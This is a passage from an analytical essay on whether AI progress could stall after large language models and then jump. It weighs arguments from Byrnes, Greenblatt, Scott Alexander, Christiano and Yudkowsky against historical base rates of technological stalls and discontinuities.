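Another commenter replied that engineers copying a finished design may not follow the order in which it developed. Inventors built the modern steam engine by improving simpler engines that already worked. Someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the final piece is in place.

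Byrnes answered that partial versions may well work, but not well enough to do anything LLMs can't. That is plausible for a method built from scratch that has to compete with LLMs. It is less plausible if researchers can add some of the brain's innovations to an LLM, because even one might then improve the best existing system. Byrnes doubts that they can. He thinks LLM researchers already know about the brain's other useful tricks and lack only the cortex's learning algorithm.

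### What accumulated computing power can do

A jump could also come from a compute overhang. Suppose LLMs stop improving for seven years while laboratories keep buying chips. If the computation available for the largest training run grows 5-fold a year, it will be about 78,000 (5⁷) times as large by the end. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4 it grew faster, nearly 12-fold a year on the figures given earlier.

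If laboratories stop raising their budgets, their computation grows only as chips get cheaper. At 1.4-fold growth a year, they would have about 10 times as much after seven years. The commenter who priced a human lifetime of thinking expected a similar rate, with the cost falling from $200,000 to about $30,000 in five years, or 1.46-fold a year. The size of an overhang therefore depends heavily on whether investors keep paying for chips during a stall.

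Even 78,000 times as much computation would not put AI ahead of its old trend, because that trend already included growth in computation. Greenblatt's estimate of 15-fold annual growth in effective compute might, for example, consist of 5 times as much computation and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient each year. Over seven years, the old trend would have multiplied effective compute by 15⁷, or about 171 million. Growth in computation accounts for a factor of 78,000, and the remaining factor of about 2,200 would have come from the seven years of better algorithms that the stall prevented.

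The table gives the results for both rates of growth in computation, always measured against the same 15-fold trend.

| After a seven-year stall | Computation grows 5-fold a year | Computation grows 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in computation | 78,000 times | 10.5 times |
| Old-trend progress from computation alone | 4.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Efficiency gain needed to return to the trend | 2,200 times | 16 million times |
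| Efficiency gain needed to end two years ahead | 490,000 times | 3.6 billion times |

So in the fast-growth case, a new method that used the accumulated chips no more efficiently than LLMs did when the stall began would deliver about four years of progress at once. That would be dramatic, but AI would still be almost three years behind the old trend. Accumulated computation by itself lets AI catch up to that trend at most, and usually only partway. The exception is a stall in which computation grows much faster than it did before.

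An overshoot also requires a better method, either one that is far more efficient at any scale or one whose advantage grows with scale. In the second case, if the method's compute-equivalent gain is 1 at the start of the stall and rises in proportion to the computation used, then 78,000 times as much computation produces a gain of 78,000 and raises effective compute about 6 billion-fold. That is 36 times the trend level, or 1.3 years ahead. With only 10.5 times as much computation, the same method raises effective compute about 110-fold, which is less than two years of progress at the trend rate, over a stall of seven years.

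Byrnes's forecast hardly depends on any of this. If his method needs 2 × 10²² operations, the computation that trained GPT-4 could have trained a thousand such systems. The overhang already exists, and a stall would only add to it. He also expects that by the time anyone can build a human-level AI, there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them. He describes a "neuroscience overhang" as well, made up of some 100,000 papers about the details of the brain. He thinks that once researchers understood the brain's basic algorithm, they could quickly use those papers to fill in whatever was missing.

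### Greenblatt's objections

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt disputed Byrnes's idea that a new paradigm would go from irrelevant to superintelligent with so little work. He didn't rule out a new paradigm, or even one that speeds up progress a great deal.

Byrnes argues that because the core is simple, it will take little work to develop. Greenblatt replies that LLMs have a simple core too. He says a 30-page guide could explain most of it, yet getting from the basic idea to current models took many years of research. He also thinks the brain is much more complicated than an LLM. Byrnes thinks people overestimate the brain's complexity, but even if he is right, a simple description doesn't guarantee quick development.

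Greenblatt also expects the first versions to be weak, and he thinks developers would combine them with LLMs or train them on human writing to get useful results sooner, which would make performance rise more gradually. Byrnes replied that copying might get in the way of understanding. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, for example, she asks what he means, and a reflex to repeat his words would not help her learn. Greenblatt answered that people learn a great deal from one another, and that a new method only has to make some use of human data. Greenblatt seems right, since developers could try many ways of combining the new method with human data and would need only one to work.

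Byrnes's second reply was that he is "off the hook" as long as a combined system is no better than an LLM, because his claim concerns only the stretch between beating LLMs and superintelligence. This protects his claim by narrowing it. Imagine that LLMs score 100 on some index and gain 10 points a year, while a new method starts at 0 and gains 60 a year. The new method catches up with LLMs after two years, at 120. If superintelligence is at 240, it arrives two years later. The best score would rise by 120 points in those last two years, a gain that would take twelve years at the old rate.

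If LLMs start at 160 instead, the new method overtakes them at 192 and reaches 240 in less than ten months. Better LLMs shorten the visible period, consistent with Byrnes's argument, but they also shrink the jump, here from 120 points to 48.

Byrnes and Greenblatt draw different lessons from board games. Byrnes notes that getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, and making it far better than any human took very little more. Greenblatt points out that chess and Go programs as a whole took many years to cross the human range. He estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play, which he defines as a climb of 5.5 standard deviations among human players. For general AI, he guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same climb would take about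 38,000 times as much effective compute, or nearly four years at the trend of 15-fold growth a year. Byrnes could reply that this guess is based on the paradigm he expects to be replaced.

Greenblatt's most important objection is that he expects the new method to need an enormous amount of compute when it first works. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

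Byrnes tried to answer this kind of argument in advance. He wrote that if progress is going to be gradual, some specific bottleneck must be slowing it down. He couldn't think of one that would let the method do impressive things but still keep it short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work.

Greenblatt offered one, computational efficiency. Early versions might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, and it would take time to bring that down. At the price given earlier, such a training run would cost about $200 million, which is affordable for a large laboratory but not for a small group. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, closing the gap would take more than six years. Closing it in two would require them to become about 32 times as efficient each year.

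Byrnes expects researchers to fix most of the inefficiency while the method is still obscure, since nobody would tolerate a year-long training run that a few months of work could speed up. He also argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the long series of LLM efficiency gains depends on features a brain-like AI would not share. These are reasons to expect fast improvement, but they don't establish a rate close to 32-fold a year.

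Greenblatt has therefore met the challenge to name a bottleneck, though neither of them has shown how quickly researchers would remove it. The weakest part of Byrnes's forecast is the claim that a small, unknown group could afford the whole process. The AI news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that investors are already putting very large sums into alternatives to LLMs. If one of these alternatives began to work, its backers could run it on a big cluster long before it was efficient.

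A jump could still happen in a large data centre. Greenblatt accepts that a new method could scale up quickly if the data centres built for LLMs were available. An expensive early version might then become far more capable within a year or two simply because its developers gave it more chips. This route to a jump seems more likely than the one Byrnes describes, and it depends less on his guesses about the brain.

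### How much warning there would be

If Byrnes is right, a quiet period in AI is not evidence of safety, because the method that leads to superintelligence would look like a minor research topic until shortly before superintelligence arrived. He compares it to probabilistic programming today, which has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but otherwise gets little attention.

Byrnes doesn't expect developers to release early versions either, because a cheap method creates little pressure to earn money and an engineer could achieve more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers. In the interview with Shapira, he said he expects either catastrophe or utopia before mass job losses, while Shapira expects a wave of unemployment first. Byrnes thinks people who wait for that wave before they prepare will be too late. He thinks even a leading group that chose to slow down for safety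 tests could gain only months.

A long period without a discovery is evidence that the next one is further off. In the earlier example, where the rate of discovery is unknown, ten years without a discovery lower the chance of one in the coming year from 22% to about 6%. But those years are not evidence about how abruptly a discovery would take effect. After ten quiet years, someone could reasonably think a jump is less likely to come soon and still expect almost no warning before it.

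The warning would be longer on Greenblatt's path. For more than a year before superintelligence became cheap, at least one developer would have a very expensive system that could already do much of the work of AI research. Outsiders would get this warning only if the developer told them about the system.

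## The case that new methods take over without a long stall or a large jump

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks we can forecast AI by extending today's trend even if LLMs never reach AGI. In May 2026 he argued that past discoveries let scaling continue after the previous method had stopped improving with more computation. LLMs still improve with scale, so the leading laboratories have little reason to gamble on replacing them. If LLMs stop improving, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories try alternatives that researchers have already proposed. He then expects one of them to work and progress to resume where LLMs left off, at the old rate.

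He doesn't expect a long development period either. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building up to large training runs, and the computing power for such runs now exists.

In this scenario, a new method would take over from LLMs after a short pause. This requires the replacement to be ready within months and not far ahead of LLMs when it arrives. Alexander's post is mostly about the timing, and Christiano made the best-known argument about the size of the jump.

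### A rule for guessing the wait

Alexander estimates when the next big discovery will come from how long ago the last one came. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that things continue for about as long as they already have. In a companion post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he explains it with geysers. A visitor who knows only that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption within the hour, but if it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely.

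The reasoning assumes that the visitor arrives at a random point between two eruptions. The share of the interval that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Suppose *a* years have passed. For more than *t* years to remain, that share must be below a/(a + t), so the probability of waiting more than *t* further years is also

a/(a + t).

For the second geyser, the chance of an eruption within the hour is 1 − 10/70, or 86%.

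The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of going more than three more years without an equally important advance is 9/12, or 75%. The chance of such an advance within three years is therefore 25%. The table shows the rest of this forecast and a forecast for an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

| Further wait | As important as the transformer | As important as deep learning |
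|---|---|---|
| 10% chance it is shorter than | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 25% chance it is shorter than | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| Median | 9 years | 16 years |
| 25% chance it is longer than | 27 years | 48 years |
| 10% chance it is longer than | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander cites the medians and the 25% chances of a short wait. A 25% chance within three to five years is enough to answer the people he is addressing, who dismiss AGI as too distant to worry about. He mentions the distribution's heavy tail but gives no figures for it. The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next transformer and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81. Someone who expects slow progress could cite those numbers with equal justification.

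The formula also gives only about a 5% chance (0.5/9.5) of a transformer-sized advance within six months. Alexander's case for a short pause therefore depends on his other claim, that the next method already exists and laboratories only have to try it.

### Whether the rule suits discoveries

Lindy's law usually describes how long technologies and ideas stay in use. Cook (2012), in *The Lindy effect*, sets out the standard mathematics, in which lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution with some exponent *c*. The chance that something *a* years old lasts *t* more years is then (*a*/(*a* + *t*))<sup>*c*</sup>. Cook notes that the average lifetime is finite only if *c* is above 1. Alexander's figures use *c* = 1, so the median wait is nine years but the average wait is infinite.

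With an exponent of 2, the average further wait is nine years, but the median drops to 3.7 years and the chance of waiting more than 27 years drops from 25% to 6%. Both versions fit the rule of thumb that a thing will last about as long again as it already has, and nobody has enough data on AI paradigms to choose between them.

Ord showed in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that the law also arises from the random-arrival model when nobody knows the rate. If we knew that such advances came once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years would be 28%, close to Alexander's 25%. But the chance of waiting more than 27 years would be 5% instead of 25%, and of waiting more than 81 years about 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 10. Not knowing the rate therefore hardly changes the forecast for the next few years, but it accounts for almost all of the chance of a very long wait.

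Ord also notes that experiments have confirmed the Lindy effect for some categories of things but not others. Alexander's list of landmarks is too short for a proper test, but one case is instructive. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given the same forecast Alexander makes today, with a median wait of nine years. The next landmark on his list came 34 years later. The rule gave a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so this case doesn't refute it, but anyone who had planned around the median would have been badly wrong.

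The forecast depends even more on the choice of landmark than on the exponent. If AGI needs only another step like the reasoning models of 2024, the median wait is two years. If it needs something as basic as the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, the median is 59 years, with a 25% chance of more than 177. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks the missing ideas are comparable to gradient descent, could accept Alexander's rule and still forecast a long wait.

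Alexander calls Lindy's law a "useful upper bound" because the number of AI researchers is growing fast and AI systems may soon add to their work. If, for example, research effort doubles every three years and we measure the transformer's age by total effort since 2017 instead of calendar time, researchers would match the past nine years' effort in the next 2.7 years. The median wait would therefore fall to 2.7 years, with a 25% chance of a wait longer than 5.6 years.

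That calculation assumes that discoveries don't get harder. Alexander himself says that in most fields, more researchers and harder problems roughly cancel out, so the time between advances stays about constant. If AI is like most fields, calendar time is the right measure, and the very long waits remain possible.

### Why the next method might start small

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a large jump is unlikely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody usually builds the worse version first. People have a strong incentive to do so if the worse version would also be valuable. He wrote that anyone who could raise money to train an AGI capable of taking over the world could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it, and then enjoyed six months of "absurd profits".

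In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano added that the size of a jump depends on how much effort a field has already attracted. Single projects often start working suddenly when someone adds a missing trick. He doesn't expect this of the best system in a well-funded field, because its developers have already made the easy improvements. He thinks AlphaGo broke the trend in Go because a large laboratory entered a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. He thinks even this jump was worth only a few years of progress. He allowed that a competing approach that improves faster could produce a giant advance, but he bet that people would adopt it while it was still slightly worse than the old one.

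Yudkowsky answered that some inventions do nothing until they cross a threshold. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not just aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Similarly, whether a nuclear chain reaction grows or shrinks depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size if that average is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. An engineer could call the difference between the two reactor designs tiny. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold.

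His other main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment of the human brain, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for a long time. AI companies, however, are trying to make their systems useful, so they would make such improvements as soon as they could. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years and only then hires a sales department. Sales shoot up, but only because the company had overlooked something its competitors would not.

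Yudkowsky replied that a modest change to a chimpanzee-like brain still produced abilities in a huge range of new fields. So such changes exist, he argued, and AI developers might come across one whether or not evolution was selecting for those abilities.

I think Christiano's view is the better forecast for crowded areas of research. The human example proves that a small change can have very wide effects, but it doesn't show that a well-funded industry would miss every useful step on the way there. Alexander makes a similar point about self-improvement. Programs that help researchers write code already speed up AI research a little, so Yudkowsky's argument depends on a large gap between slightly helpful systems and superintelligent ones, a specific claim that needs specific evidence. According to Alexander, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

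His argument is weaker for a method that develops with little attention, as Byrnes expects the next paradigm to do. Most AI funding today goes to LLMs, and competition among LLM developers produces the intermediate steps between one LLM and the next. It produces far fewer such steps for a different approach until that approach shows enough promise to attract its own funding.

Even where the argument holds, it limits only the size of the steps. A long stall is still possible, because forty years could pass before anyone builds the first, slightly worse version of a new method.

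A smooth trend can also have sudden effects. To illustrate Yudkowsky's view, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200, though its IQ grows at the same rate throughout. So even if new methods take over and progress continues at the old rate, AI's ability to help or harm people could still change very abruptly.

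### How overlapping methods make a steady trend

Alexander quotes a comment on the published debate in which Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of text prediction. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that progress consists of "stacked sigmoids", or successive S-curves. Each method improves slowly at first, then faster, then levels off as it nears its limits. The trend stops if nobody finds the next method, so Gwern considered it important news that GPT-3 had stayed on the trend.

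Suppose each method improves an index by 2 points in its first year, then by 4, 6, 8, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 points in the following years, and then stops. Its cumulative gain follows an S-curve that levels off at 50 points. If a new method starts every five years, the old and new methods together add 10 points every year from year 6 on. The table shows the yearly gain when the second method starts on time in year 6, two years late and five years late. Every later method starts five years after the one before it.

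| Year | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method only | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second starts in year 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second starts in year 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second starts in year 11 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

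A two-year delay slows progress by 40% for four years. A five-year delay stops it in year 10. In both cases the old rate eventually returns, but the index stays 20 or 50 points below the level it would otherwise have reached. In Alexander's forecast, too, the time lost in the pause is never made up if progress resumes from wherever LLMs stopped, at the same rate.

The trend stays perfectly steady only if the second method starts in year 6, when the first is still gaining 8 points a year. Someone therefore has to develop the replacement while the old method still seems to be working well. This fits poorly with Alexander's claim that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms until LLMs stop improving. His best reply is that start-ups and academics can do the early work, and that existing data centres would let a new method skip most of its slow early years.

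*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives an example of the trend ending. The aircraft speed record rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, as each replaced one that had reached its limits. The last generation, ramjets, reached a maximum of about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, and the record still stands.

The post also applies Lindy's law to AI progress. It counts seven years of rapid scaling since 2019, which gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two more years and a 50% chance that it ends within seven. All seven years belong to the LLM paradigm, so we can treat this as a rough estimate of how long LLMs will keep improving and compare it with the nine-year median for the next transformer-sized advance. If the two are independent, there is a 54% chance that LLMs stop improving before their successor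 arrives, and a 39% chance that they stop more than five years before. Alexander's rule, used consistently, therefore makes a long stall quite likely.

He could fairly object that the two aren't independent, since laboratories would search much harder once LLMs stopped improving. He also offers Lindy's law only as a default for people who distrust detailed models of AI progress. But the prediction of a short pause would again depend on what the laboratories would find when they started to search.

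### What is on the shelf

Alexander's main evidence that they would find something is that it has happened before. However, his list of landmarks contains only the ancestors of today's LLMs, so each method on it has a successor. It leaves out approaches that led nowhere, such as hand-written rules, which occupied much of the field for decades. A list of aircraft engines made when ramjets were new would have looked just as encouraging.

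Having many untested proposals also doesn't guarantee that one will work. If there are 20, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. But if they all lack the same undiscovered idea, they will all fail, and trying more of them won't help. Even LeCun expected his alternative to LLMs to take at least a decade.

Testing takes time as well, and a laboratory might need very large training runs to detect an improvement that depends on scale. If each serious trial took six months, a laboratory that could run two at a time would need five years to test 20 proposals. Ten such laboratories could finish in six months, but only if they divided up the list instead of all starting with the same favourites.

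## What other technologies show about waits and steps

Gas-discharge lamps, which make light by passing a current through a gas, once went almost 20 years without much improvement. Arc-discharge lamps, which were still improving, overtook them, but gas-discharge lamps then regained the lead with a large advance. The marketing researchers Sood and Tellis use this case to argue that technologies improve in spurts, with many flat periods in between. But only gas-discharge lamps had stalled, so buyers could still get better lighting by switching to arc-discharge lamps.

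### How long technologies wait

To see how typical such gaps are, Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, collected records for 25 technologies in six markets: outdoor lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. Following the method of Sood and Tellis's *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), they searched journals, press releases, museum records and company reports. They used one measure of performance for each market, such as light per watt. They recorded the best product on sale each year and counted any improvement, however small, as a step.

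Their "Step And Wait" model treats performance as flat between steps. It draws waits and step sizes from gamma distributions, a flexible family that includes the exponential distribution used earlier for waits between discoveries. Each technology has its own typical wait and step size. The table gives the model's averages for six technologies, with the steps converted from logarithms.

| Technology | Introduced | Average wait (years) | Average step | Equivalent growth per year |
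|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 1879 | 19.7 | 1.1 times | 0.6% |
| Gas-discharge lamps | 1932 | 14.0 | 1.3 times | 1.9% |
| Magnetic storage | 1937 | 1.3 | 1.4 times | 32% |
| Copper and aluminium cable | 1962 | 5.2 | 12 times | 61% |
| LCD monitors | 1967 | 3.3 | 1.6 times | 16% |
| Optical storage | 1982 | 10.8 | 3.6 times | 13% |

Across all 25 technologies, the median wait is 4.5 years and the median step is a 68% improvement. Only four technologies have average waits of more than ten years, and three of those are lamps.

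These waits probably overstate how often progress stopped. A company may have had a better prototype years before it sold the product, and the researchers assumed that nothing improved between the steps they recorded. They also had no data on research spending.

The data give weak support for expecting a big jump after a long wait, because the relationship between waits and steps reverses after adjustment for other factors. In the raw data the correlation between the two is −0.32, so technologies with longer waits tended to take smaller steps. Incandescent lamps, for example, had long waits and small steps. After the researchers adjusted for a technology's age, its competitors and its earlier history, technologies with long average waits in the past took somewhat larger steps.

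When more technologies competed in a market, each improved in smaller steps, with longer waits between them. The smaller steps fit Christiano's view that crowded fields rarely make large jumps. The longer waits count against the idea that competition keeps stalls short, although the study measured competition by the number of rival technologies, not by the money or people behind them.

### Quiet years are easier to forecast than steps

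To test their model, Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of each record and forecast them from the rest. The model's median error was 0.13, against 0.30 for an exponential trend like Moore's law. Without the extra information about competitors and history, the model's error was 0.20, only a little better than the 0.24 from assuming no change.

The median does not reflect some very large errors. The model had no measurable error on five technologies, presumably because their performance stayed flat as predicted, but its errors were 1.39 for LED lamps and laser printers and 1.61 for magneto-optical storage. Its mean error across all 25 technologies was 0.41, almost the same as the exponential trend's 0.42. So the model was good at identifying technologies that would stay flat for a few years, but it was little help with those about to jump.

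### Jumps far above the trend

A step after a wait may only return a technology to its earlier trend. AI Impacts looked for rarer jumps, in which an advance came at least ten years earlier than the trend predicted. It asked for examples of abrupt progress, chose measures related to each, and examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty trends had at least one such jump, and 15 had a jump of a century or more. In 12 trends (32%), a jump of a century or more also stood out clearly from the earlier data. Because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, it treats these shares as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

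Ten events account for all the clear century-sized jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each of them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
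- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor, discovered in 1987, that works at an unusually high temperature.

About half of these involved a new kind of technology overtaking an old one, as a new AI paradigm might. But several famous inventions caused no clear jump of even ten years' worth of progress on the measures AI Impacts checked. Penicillin caused no clear drop of that size in syphilis deaths, and the printing press caused none in book prices, though the price data are poor.

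Transatlantic flight shows how steady improvement can cause a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner six years later. But the aeroplane couldn't cross an ocean, so it had no effect on the Atlantic speed record. By the time aeroplanes had enough range, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the liners. Grace thinks someone watching rockets could similarly have predicted the jump that missiles caused, because a rocket has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent.

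If a new AI method follows this pattern, it may improve smoothly and visibly long before it beats LLMs at anything. People would then get a warning only if they were watching the right measure of its progress.

Other jumps had more to do with demand than with discovery. Germany built the Paris Gun largely to frighten Parisians, and it wasn't much use as a weapon. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss.

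Jumps were also much more common on some kinds of measure than on others, as this table from AI Impacts' counts shows.

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends examined | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Size of ships | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Basic physical quantity | Light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Overall performance of a product | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
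| Other | Total books produced | 8 | 1 | 1 |

None of the six trends in overall performance had a jump equal to a century of progress at the previous rate. If such jumps were as common in these trends as in the whole sample, the chance of finding none would be about 5%. This is modest evidence that jumps are rarer on the measures people care about most. The reason may be that an engineer can usually get an extreme value of one feature by sacrificing the others, which doesn't improve overall performance as much.

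Measuring jumps in years also makes them look larger where progress used to be slow. If a technology improves by 1% a year, a sudden doubling equals 70 years of progress. At 50% a year, the same doubling equals 1.7 years. Explosives had become only about four times as powerful for their weight over a thousand years, which is partly why nuclear weapons count as a jump of some 7,000 years. AI improves much faster, so an advance has to be much larger to count as a ten-year jump.

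The size of a jump also depends on the trend used for comparison. Grace puts the *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But warship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and if that is the right comparison, the ship was 11 or 13 years ahead.

### Whether lost ground is recovered

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied costs instead of performance. They took 53 technologies, repeatedly placed themselves at a past date, and forecast later costs using only the data available by then. Their model is a random walk with drift:

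y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock. The forecast starts from the latest cost and continues the average past change. The price of solar panels, for example, had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and under the model there was only about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Trends sometimes break, but Farmer and Lafond found that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Forecasts still become much less certain further into the future, because random yearly shocks add up. Suppose we have 20 years of data in which the natural logarithm of a technology's cost falls by an average of 0.1 a year, with yearly shocks that are also typically 0.1. The central forecast for ten years ahead is 37% of today's cost, and a range of one standard deviation either way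 runs from 25% to 54%.

In a random walk, costs resume their usual rate of change after a stall, without making up the lost progress. Older models assumed that costs return to a fixed trend line, so a slow period should be followed by a catch-up. In the earlier example of an AI index that gains 10 points a year and sticks at 120, the fixed line predicts 160 in year 6, while the random walk predicts 130 if the underlying rate is still 10.

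Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk model made better forecasts on average, especially over short periods. They also found signs that changes persist, so a year of slow progress tends to be followed by another. Both results are reasons not to expect a full catch-up after a stall. However, many of their records had only 15 or 20 data points, too few to test this separately for each technology.

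Waits and steps can be consistent with this. If steps come at random and their size doesn't depend on the wait, performance is still a random walk with drift, but one that moves in jumps. Take a technology that improves by 68% every 4.5 years on average. If one wait lasts nine years, the trend implies two such steps, or a 2.8-fold improvement. A single 68% step leaves the technology about 40% below that level. It would need an unusually large step to catch up, and an even larger one to overshoot.

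### Algorithms that never improved much

Algorithms, the procedures computers use to solve problems, are closer to AI than lamps or bridges are. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) grouped them into families by the problem they solve and asked how much more work the same computing power could do after each improvement. Their data came from 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers, according to *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, a working paper from the same project.

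About half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved so much that people could use the algorithms in radically different ways. For problems of moderate size, 30–43% of the families gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

Half of the algorithm families hardly improved, and more than a quarter of the rest improved transformatively. That figure covers each family's whole history, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came in one step. An MIT News item reposted as *How Fast do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) reports that families averaged eight algorithms, only a few of which were more efficient. So the many untried alternatives to LLMs that Alexander counts on may not include a better method.

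The gains also depend on the size of the problem. If an old algorithm needs n² operations and a new one needs n × log₂ n, the new one is about 100 times as fast when n is a thousand and 50,000 times as fast when n is a million. Some improvements in AI also give larger gains at larger scales.

Some families may have stopped improving because nothing better was possible. For example, mathematicians have proved that sorting a list by comparing its items takes at least a certain number of comparisons. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for learning, and the brain is evidence that much more efficient learning is possible. So the 50% figure shows that long stalls are common in algorithms, but it isn't a direct estimate of the chance that AI will stall.

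### What makes a record look smooth

The studies seem to disagree most sharply about telecommunications. In Sood and colleagues' data, copper cables improved 12-fold in an average step and optical fibre 9-fold. But AI Impacts, which multiplied the amount of data a link could carry by the distance it could carry it, found no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015. The 12-fold step for copper equalled only about five years of copper's average progress, so a large step in performance need not be a large jump in years. AI Impacts also tracked the best technology available at any time, and performance by that measure continued to improve as one technology replaced another.

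Averaging has a similar effect. A product that improves in random steps, one every 4.5 years on average, has an 80% chance of not improving in any given year. In an industry with 20 such products that improve independently, the chance that none improves in a given year is about 1%, and each step moves the industry's average only slightly. Cost records combine many small changes in materials, factories and designs in much the same way.

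A broad index of AI capability is likely to move more smoothly than one product's performance and less smoothly than an industry's average cost. One company's best model improves in steps, at each release, and its score on one test can jump when it masters a single skill. An index covering several companies and many skills should be smoother. But an LLM's skills don't improve independently, because they all depend on the same network. A better learning method could raise them all at once, as Byrnes expects, and averaging over more skills would not smooth that out.

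### What the base rates support

Waits of several years are ordinary for a single technology. If steps come at random, 4.5 years apart on average, about one wait in nine lasts more than ten years. A stall in a whole field should be less common because it requires every competing technology to stop improving at about the same time. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

Century-sized jumps are rare. Grace found clear ones at an average rate of 0.1% a year per trend, which implies about a 2% chance over twenty years. They made up 1.4% of new data points, or 4.9% in trends that had at least one. AI Impacts' choice of trends probably makes these rates too high, but long stretches of early history when little was changing pull the yearly figure down. AI Impacts considered several reasons why AGI might be an exception and found none convincing, though it still regards the question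 as open.

A much smaller jump would matter for AI. Greenblatt set the threshold for a huge jump at two years of progress. In the Step And Wait data, the median technology took steps worth more than four years of its average growth, but most of those steps only made up for the wait before them. None of these studies reports how often a technology ends up two to ten years ahead of its trend, which is the most useful number for this debate.

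They don't show how often a jump follows a stall either. The Step And Wait data give little reason to expect a larger step after a longer wait, and the cost records suggest that technologies often don't make up lost time. There is better evidence about what happens after a jump. Fifteen of AI Impacts' 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Record temperatures for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then began rising by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a jump in AI could be the start of faster progress. A jump could also be followed by a long stall, as when the Egyptians finished their tallest pyramid and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

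## Stalls and jumps in AI before large language models

AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs is probably the strongest candidate for a jump in AI before large language models, and the contest's records are good enough to check this. AlexNet, a deep network from the University of Toronto, had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the best entry that used older methods. A year later, almost everyone in the contest was using deep networks.

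### ImageNet step by step

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people labelled by hand. From 2010, teams trained programs on about 1.2 million of them, and the programs then had to identify new photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses per photograph and was marked wrong if none was right. The figures to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), and the 2015 figure comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

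| Year | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 11.7% | 6.7% | 3.57% |
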